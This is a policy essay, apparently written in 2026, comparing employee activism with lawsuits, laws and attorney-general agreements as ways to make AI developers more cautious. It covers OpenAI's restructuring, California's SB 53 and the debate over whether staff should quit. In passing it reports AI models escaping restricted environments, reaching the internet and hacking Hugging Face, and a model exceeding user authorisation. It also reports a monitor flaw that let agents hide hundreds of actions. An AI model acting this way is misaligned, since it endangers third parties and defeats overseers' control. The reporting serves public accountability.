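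The case for employee influence is stronger here than anywhere else in the sequence. Staff, including the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had already argued for outside access, and managers had resisted. Reuters reported that both companies had tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open shortly before the METR deal. But METR was also pressing for better terms, and the day before the announcement it publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The companies might have made the same concessions to METR without pressure from employees.

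Employees may also have influenced the companies through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He writes that once a few had done this, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. This is first-hand testimony that job candidates can influence developers, but Amodei is a chief executive defending his strategy, and he names no example. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to seem a good fit, which would mislead the rival company. Altman matched the evaluator pledge too quickly to have heard from recruiters who lost candidates over it, but he could have foreseen what they would say.

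Political pressure seems to explain what OpenAI delivered better than it explains the original pledges. Both companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment, after Amodei and Altman had made their pledges. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it cited the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of the pledge, as one would expect if OpenAI was doing only what its agreement with the government required. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act. That overstates what OpenAI wrote, which was only that the assessments "also support" its commitments.

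California sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents in the week of the announcement. Transluce dated its own announcement 13 November, so the parties had probably agreed on terms before the suit, although OpenAI may have expected to be sued.

### OpenAI's second pause

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and faults in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training.

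This pause fits the incident explanation almost exactly, because it followed a particular failure, dealt with that failure and ended after the repairs. The timing also fits the employee explanation, since workers had been calling for a pause less than two weeks earlier. But they had wanted development to wait for proper safeguards in general, and OpenAI waited only for one set of repairs.

Some of the change may outlast the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments, which continues to restrict researchers after training resumes. Outsiders can't yet tell how well this works. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its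 production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while this pause was in force. The model tended to exceed what users had authorised, the same kind of fault that had led to the break-in. Since the rushed launch of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI's leaders had seen what an uncontrolled model could do to another company, and they faced more scrutiny from politicians and their own staff. The repeated accidents are the simplest explanation for why OpenAI held Astra back when it had rushed GPT-4o. Commercial caution could also explain the decision, because a public failure by a released model could have hurt OpenAI's sales and its planned share offering.

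### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's latest decision, to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, is the hardest to attribute to an accident, because Amodei said no accident had prompted it. By the time he announced it on 30 November, the company had used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow, including capabilities leaders. A company racing at full speed would find those leaders the hardest to spare.

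Employees at Anthropic had been asking for caution since at least September, before the delay, but no published account describes managers resisting the demand or giving in to it. Amodei had argued for the same policy in September and was now proposing a law along those lines, so his own views are enough to explain the delay. The company also had a political motive, because legislators may be more willing to listen to a company that has tried its own proposal.

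The commercial cost of the six-week delay seems to have been bearable. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, but on the morning of 30 November they were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85. Other news may have moved the price.

Critics think Anthropic gave up far too little. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds that inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 360 and 540. Amodei had written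 in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On Häggström's assumption, the proposed legal wait would provide roughly the lower end of that, and Anthropic's wait would provide far less. Even these totals may overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

Anthropic presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it can drop them more easily than it dropped its pledge in February. Amodei says the company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security in January. By then Anthropic will have been listed for less than two months, and OpenAI will have been training again since October.

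## Advocacy aimed at AI institutions, and how it compares

Anthropic can end its training delay whenever its leaders choose, just as it ended its pledge to pause. Advocates who want commitments that a company cannot withdraw on its own have turned to attorneys general, courts and legislatures. They have won stronger commitments than employees have, but officials have only begun to enforce them.

### The charity that controlled OpenAI

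OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the commercial company it created in 2019 answered to the nonprofit's board, which dismissed Altman in 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation should run the business, while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, the nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

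The plan could not safely go ahead if the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. People who benefit from a charity can rarely sue to protect it, so a state's attorney general acts for them. OpenAI's nonprofit, which is meant to benefit all of humanity, is registered in Delaware and based in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

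The public campaign came later. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The head of one member, quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, valued the assets at more than $300 billion. Later that month, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers published an open letter asking both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had listened to civic leaders and both attorneys general. But it did not accept the coalition's case, and ten days later OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the coalition of "serious misconceptions".

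The letters didn't prompt the review, which Jennings had opened six months earlier. They may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to change its plan less than four weeks after the petition. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The office has an interest in saying so, but its account is still more convincing, because Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court to block the plan and the signatories had no comparable power. Former staff could tell officials and the public what OpenAI had promised in its early years, but the final agreements don't show which demands came from them.

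The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
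| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, plus more shares if their value rises at least tenfold |

OpenAI gave up part of its plan but kept what it most needed commercially. It removed the cap on investors' profits and can now sell shares to the public. The agreement is a large gain for safety compared with the 2024 plan but a loss compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and Not For Private Gain describes it as both.

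### What the agreement has changed

The most important concession addresses profit pressure. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors deciding safety and security issues must consider only OpenAI's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it.

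Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had also held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this testimony but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The committee already had its authority in September 2024, so if the delays came before October 2025, the agreement preserved a working safeguard rather than creating one.

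The testimony about two formal delays is also at least some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. This weakens an early criticism from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever done so.

The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The agreement covers safety decisions like these, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them in time. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have dedicated staff.

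The nonprofit's independence is also limited. In September 2026, every member of its board except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had not yet done so. The nonprofit's right to extra shares if the company grows tenfold within 15 years could tempt its directors to favour speed. The agreement could therefore become another case of decoupling, with strong formal powers that few people have the time or motive to use. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to reopen the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

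### Laws in force and laws to come

The restructuring agreement binds only one company, whereas laws can also bind its competitors. But many of the duties legislators have approved for frontier developers have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Position on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
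| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models; for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo audits | Audits begin in 2028 |

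No authority appears to have penalised a frontier developer under any of these laws yet. It is too early for penalties under New York's law or the Illinois audit requirement. The Commission has had its powers for only four months. It can demand information, restrict a model's availability in the EU and fine the model's developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

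California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), and Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and technical investigators to enforce the state's AI laws. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and requires them to share some internal risk assessments confidentially, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Critics have accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, but no court has ruled on the claim.

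SB 53 also unintentionally gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking their own published frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, while keeping its older and stricter Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain compared the two. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields, and to work with outside testers. The new one omits the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

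In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to strengthen its AI safety law by requiring developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Months earlier, executives had refused a similar request from two employees. The attack probably explains most of the change, but OpenAI would also lose less by monitoring its tests if the law required its rivals to do the same.

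### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 gives some employees legal protection that the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter had to request from their employers. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send whoever files a report a monthly update on what they have done about it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

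This protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so it may not help an engineer who notices a danger while making a model more capable. It also covers only reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who supervise the employee or can deal with the problem, not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, so this part of the law might do little for him even if his account is correct. Any concerns he raised with his managers would more likely be protected.

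The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI employees, though there are proposals for one. A House discussion draft from June 2026 included whistleblower protections for them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

### Lawsuits and emergency orders

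Officials have also used older laws. On 16 November 2026 California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its models' cyberattacks, as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports. Bonta accuses the company of unfair competition, for misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. The unfair competition claim could make voluntary promises legally binding, because a court can treat it as deception if a company tells the public that it tests its models safely and then doesn't. A cautious lawyer might then advise the company to promise less, as the weaker framework suggests.

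California wants a court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than a $400,000 penalty because it could delay launches.

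The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations. A court order against OpenAI alone could help its competitors, though *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) suggests it could still send them a signal. Myrow also reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, but that the investigation could take years.

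Florida's attorney general went further, seeking a temporary order to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

The federal government has already taken a frontier developer's models offline. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. No employee campaign described so far has taken a released model out of use for that long. But the suspension was not a victory for safety advocates, and the government used rules that were not designed for AI accidents. The same administration had already tried to cut Anthropic out of military supply chains, so the company had reason to fear that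 officials would use a broader power to punish it.

### When companies write the rules

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. This advocacy was aimed at institutions, but it came from a company that the law would bind. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report, describes the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

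Critics objected most to who could stop a company and on what terms. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal body could act independently. Wiblin adds that a stop order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He finds it unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction the following year would be enough to obtain an order.

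The draft would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another clause listed the power to halt a dangerous model by "statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action". Wiblin points out that the leaked text didn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would have kept the power. He could see no reason to include the clause unless Anthropic meant to remove that power. If lawmakers had connected the two parts and passed the bill, it might have stopped a court from granting the kind of order that California requested a month later.

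Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, thought Anthropic's draft bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety, but also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable". Bullock considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, especially in its emergency powers, though he could see why someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. He was more critical of the lack of government licensing for evaluators, because he expected them to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

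*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a long reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino. Cimino said that the risk thresholds came from California law and that courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, though not one so high that the government could never use the power. He promised clearer language on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure companies can shut a model down. He also noted that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which thezvi accepts is a big improvement on earlier proposals. He said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit the states.

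Anthropic's record supports both a generous and a cynical reading. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Four months later it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it still said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Cimino says the company has always accepted that a very strong federal standard could replace state rules. That position is consistent, but Anthropic's draft law doesn't meet the company's own condition if, as Bullock and other critics argue, it is weaker than bills already before Congress.

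On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also joined President Trump in signing an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is voluntary and that the signatories promised "robust internal controls". It covers more leading developers than California's lawsuit does, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its outside assessors. A company planning a share offering might keep such a promise to avoid a public dispute with the White House, but that reason would disappear if the president lost interest.

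### The two routes side by side

| | Advocacy aimed at individuals | Advocacy aimed at institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five days when nearly all OpenAI's staff acted together; often months without a result | About four months from the Hugging Face attack to California's lawsuit; just over a year for OpenAI's restructuring |
| Reach over rivals | Usually one employer; letters across companies bind nobody | One company in a lawsuit; every large developer in the jurisdiction under a law |
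| Enforceability | None, unless the company turns a promise into a contract | Court orders and fines, so far almost unused against frontier developers |
| Durability | Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years, then dropped it | The restructuring agreement needs both sides' consent to end; Congress can override state laws |
| Cost to the advocate | Dismissal, lost shares and a damaged career | Legal costs, years of work and sometimes a subpoena |
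| Best case | Google's withdrawal from Project Maven | OpenAI's restructuring agreement |

In the best cases, Google gave up a contract, whereas OpenAI accepted limits on its future decisions that will matter only when its nonprofit uses them. Advocacy aimed at institutions has won more enforceable promises, but it is harder to point to a launch that it stopped. Kolter's two delays may be examples, if the agreement contributed to them.

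Government action can also be less durable than it looks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained very large models. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, in January 2025. Anthropic's voluntary pledge to pause lasted about twice as long. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders, but companies can spend heavily to influence the legislators who write them. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections before withdrawing $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes.

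Advocates who go to institutions usually risk less than employees do, because the company doesn't pay their wages, but they still face some pressure. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, which had helped draft SB 53, and to The Midas Project, which had criticised the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company demanded their communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Calvin, whose subpoena was delivered to his home by a sheriff, called this intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether the groups had ties to Musk, whom it was fighting in court. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he thought saying so might risk his whole career.

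### Why each route needs the other

Regulators need information that only people inside the companies have. California says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI left its detailed questions unanswered, and it has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the state several times. The lawsuit may force the company to hand over more documents, but a settlement could keep much of that information private. An employee who knows which email to ask for could save investigators months of work.

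Better information also makes fines more effective. Let *F* be the fine for breaking a rule, *q* the chance that a regulator discovers and proves the breach, and *G* what the company gains from it. A company that looks only at money obeys the rule when

*q* × *F* > *G*.

If Anthropic's sales stayed at their latest quarterly level of about $17 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be roughly $2 billion. Suppose a company could make $500 million in profit from a launch that breaks a rule. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine is about $200 million, so breaking the rule is profitable. If employees who can safely report violations raise that chance to one in two, the expected fine is about $1 billion, which is more than the launch would earn. These figures are illustrative, and the Commission would rarely impose the maximum. SB 53's fines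 are capped at $1 million per violation, which is much too small to have this effect.

Insider warnings have already reached officials. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, citing recent accidents and insiders' warnings that the pace of development was becoming more dangerous (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A researcher who fails to change her employer's mind can therefore still influence the people who regulate it. Congress has not yet passed the law the attorneys general asked for.

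Employees can also affect what their companies lobby for. Wiblin expected Anthropic's policy team to listen if staff kept objecting to the draft bill. A company can change its lobbying position more easily than a launch date, and the change could affect every developer in the country. But employees may not know what their company is asking for in private. Politico had obtained the draft before Anthropic publicly confirmed that it existed.

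Under rules that bind every competitor, a cautious company would have less reason to fear losing customers to less cautious rivals. A purely American rule wouldn't bind foreign developers unless it also applied to the models they sell in the United States. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government for tools that could support such rules. The waiting period Anthropic proposed for every developer is at least four times as long as the one it adopted alone, which suggests how much difference the rules might make.

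## Whether to urge employees to leave, stay or organise

An employee who wants stricter rules for her company can argue for them at work, resign and warn the public, or organise with her colleagues. People who share her fears about AI disagree about which she should choose. The blogger Scott Alexander made this disagreement public in autumn 2026 with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his label for a strategy that he thinks has become too popular among people worried about AI.

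Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA. Under this definition, companies that take the danger seriously must stop building frontier AI, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take the danger seriously should also quit, whether they make models more capable or try to make them safer, even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.

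### Alexander's case for staying

Alexander divides strategies into two groups. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, and Plan C covers what people would do without one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, opposes Plan C. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

1. The companies most concerned about safety race ahead and widen their lead over the rest.
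2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

This plan needs people at the leading companies who understand the danger, and resignations would remove them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so many good futures depend on Plan C. Mowshowitz accepts this and calls it Alexander's strongest point. Alexander concludes that advocates should campaign for a pause while preparing the fallback. Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should do both, but not necessarily that each person or group should. They disagree mainly about how resignations would affect each plan.

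A short calculation shows what that disagreement involves. Let *q* be the chance of a global pause, *A* the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe with a pause, and *C* the chance that it does so without one. If a wave of resignations raises *q* by *d* but lowers *C* by *h*, it improves the overall odds when

*d* × (*A* − *C*) > (1 − *q* − *d*) × *h*.

If *q* is 10 per cent, *A* is 90 per cent and *C* is 50 per cent, resignations that make a pause two percentage points more likely are worthwhile only if they lower *C* by less than about 0.9 points. If *C* is only 10 per cent, that limit rises to about 1.8 points, so pessimists about Plan C have more reason to favour leaving. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured *d* or *h*. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help even Plan C, though he is unsure. If he is right, *h* is negative and advocates face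 no trade-off.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more personal case for working at an AI company when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He thought AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play a part in that. He joined anyway, to help design the character of its Claude models. A person can take such a job without approving of the company if she believes her work reduces the danger by more than her presence adds to it. The case is strongest for work that can only be done inside the company, and weakest for work that mainly helps it release its next model.

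*Against SURA* groups safety and capabilities staff together because the strategy it criticises does, but the argument for staying is much stronger for safety staff. Even so, safety work may advance capabilities too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies select strongly against research that doesn't help them reach superintelligence. It adds that studying how neural networks work internally could make models more efficient as well as safer. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety research that slowed their launches or embarrassed them. But it fits what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

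People who stay also lose some freedom to speak. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with current and former AI company staff about the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that such interviews usually feature former employees, because culture and sometimes a lack of permission discourage current ones from talking. He thinks this is especially true at Anthropic. An employee who stays to influence her company may therefore lose much of her influence outside it.

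Some advocates recommend a middle course in which employees stay, refuse to work on anything dangerous, and make the company decide whether to fire them. Firing someone for a moral objection could attract more attention than a resignation, and colleagues would see what the company had done. However, the company could give the objector harmless work and wait for a better excuse to dismiss her.

### Whether it is wrong to take part

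The argument for leaving has two independent parts, one moral and one strategic. The moral part is that people should not help build something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who keeps doing this work needs an extremely good reason. He isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by rules rather than results), but he finds the deontological objection to the work convincing.

Buterin applies a rule he learned partly from Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because any group that believes it is the good side can use the same reasoning to justify racing. In practice, he finds, the plan amounts to much the same thing as openly nationalist calls for America to win. Buterin also fears that Plan C would breed mistrust among the safety-focused companies themselves,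 according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). This mistrust would also be a practical problem, since the plan's second step requires the companies to trust one another enough to pause together.

Alexander replied with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes. He thinks both main American parties behave viciously, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask good people to stop voting for them. He hates war, but wouldn't ask soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons together, but wouldn't want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. In each case, he says, a person should try hard to reach an agreement but not surrender alone if that fails.

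Pace answers with different analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward or arrest the second group. In another, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a rival's.

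Voting for the lesser evil does not itself risk killing everyone, whereas a careful AI company may cause the disaster it hopes to prevent, so Pace's comparisons are closer to what both sides fear. But the Mexican government in Pace's example can arrest both groups, a power no employee has. That example is a good argument for governments to stop every developer, which Alexander already wants. Only the doomsday-device example addresses what an employee should do, and it assumes that her presence does nothing to make the device less dangerous.

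The moral argument assumes that an employee's own work contributes to the danger. Evidence can support or weaken that assumption, but evidence about how easily employees can be replaced cannot settle the argument. The assumption is easier to establish for an engineer who trains a larger model than for a researcher who tests whether that model deceives people.

### Whether leaving raises the alarm

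The strategic argument for leaving publicly is that it convinces outsiders of something they would not otherwise believe. Mowshowitz thinks this obviously works. Wiblin also wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out, because he thinks AI is moving too fast to wait for governments every time a company misbehaves. He sees resignation as one of several tactics, along with investigative journalism and expert criticism.

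Jacob Coxon's exit from Anthropic is the best evidence for this argument. Mowshowitz describes it as a tipping point after the Hugging Face break-in. The pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Nate Soares, who campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. He told New York Magazine's Intelligencer that a Washington meeting began with one representative and that about six had come through by the end, asking how much time was left and what to do.

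Even after that rise, AI ranked only 22nd among the 39 issues in Shor's polling, about level with crime. Mowshowitz doubted that the full shift in opinion would hold up under closer analysis. At least one lawmaker in his account had already taken up the issue after reading a book. The polling and the meetings show that voters and politicians paid attention, but Congress has not passed a law in response.

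Coxon's timing may also have mattered more than his decision to leave. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that people had warned about AI for years without reaching far beyond their own community. By September, the break-in and OpenAI's results in mathematics had made the public more willing to listen, and Coxon had no idea how large the reaction would be. If Lambert is right, advocates can't expect the next resignation to have the same effect. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, became part of an existing story.

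A departure can also encourage people who stay to speak up, which Hirschman's simple choice between leaving and objecting doesn't capture. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger was replying to Coxon when he wrote that AI could kill everyone. He could probably have said so earlier, but Coxon gave him an occasion.

Publicity has also drawn attacks. In *AI #189*, an issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz reports that opponents were trying to discredit anyone associated with AI safety, and above all effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column on a conservative opinion site, claims that the regulation Amodei wants would put AI under the control of institutions tied to Anthropic and that movement. A departing employee who gives up her shares can still be attacked for her friendships and past employers.

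### Pausing without resigning

An employee could instead ask her company to pause without asking anyone to leave. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of this idea. In the version Irving prefers, a frontier company stops its training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the affected staff to alignment and product work rather than dismissing them. If its rivals don't follow, it resumes training.

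A pause at one company would protect much of what Alexander wants to preserve for Plan C, since the company would keep its staff and could start competing again. It could also begin soon, because one company can define a pause to suit its own teams, whereas several would first have to agree on a definition.

Irving doubts that Alexander's preferred alternative, an agreement that each company will stop if the others do, is easier to accept than stopping alone. A company that promises to stop under certain conditions must later decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have met them, and companies rarely act on such evidence, whereas a company that simply stops can watch what happens.

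Anthropic's delay in November partly resembles Irving's proposal, since the company also moved capabilities staff to safety work, and Amodei said he hoped others would find its steps useful. But he made the end of the delay depend on Anthropic's own security rather than on what competitors did, so the delay will provide little evidence about whether rivals follow a pause designed to persuade them.

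### Organising under US labour law

Alexander has since taken up a third option, labour organisation. He reports growing interest in it among employees who plan to stay, some of whom already get help from the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. He thinks staff could demand that their employer let in independent evaluators by a fixed date, disclose how it allocates computing power, or follow a fair procedure before dismissing anyone. An organised group could also help a sincere chief executive, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise if employees were ready to expose a breach.

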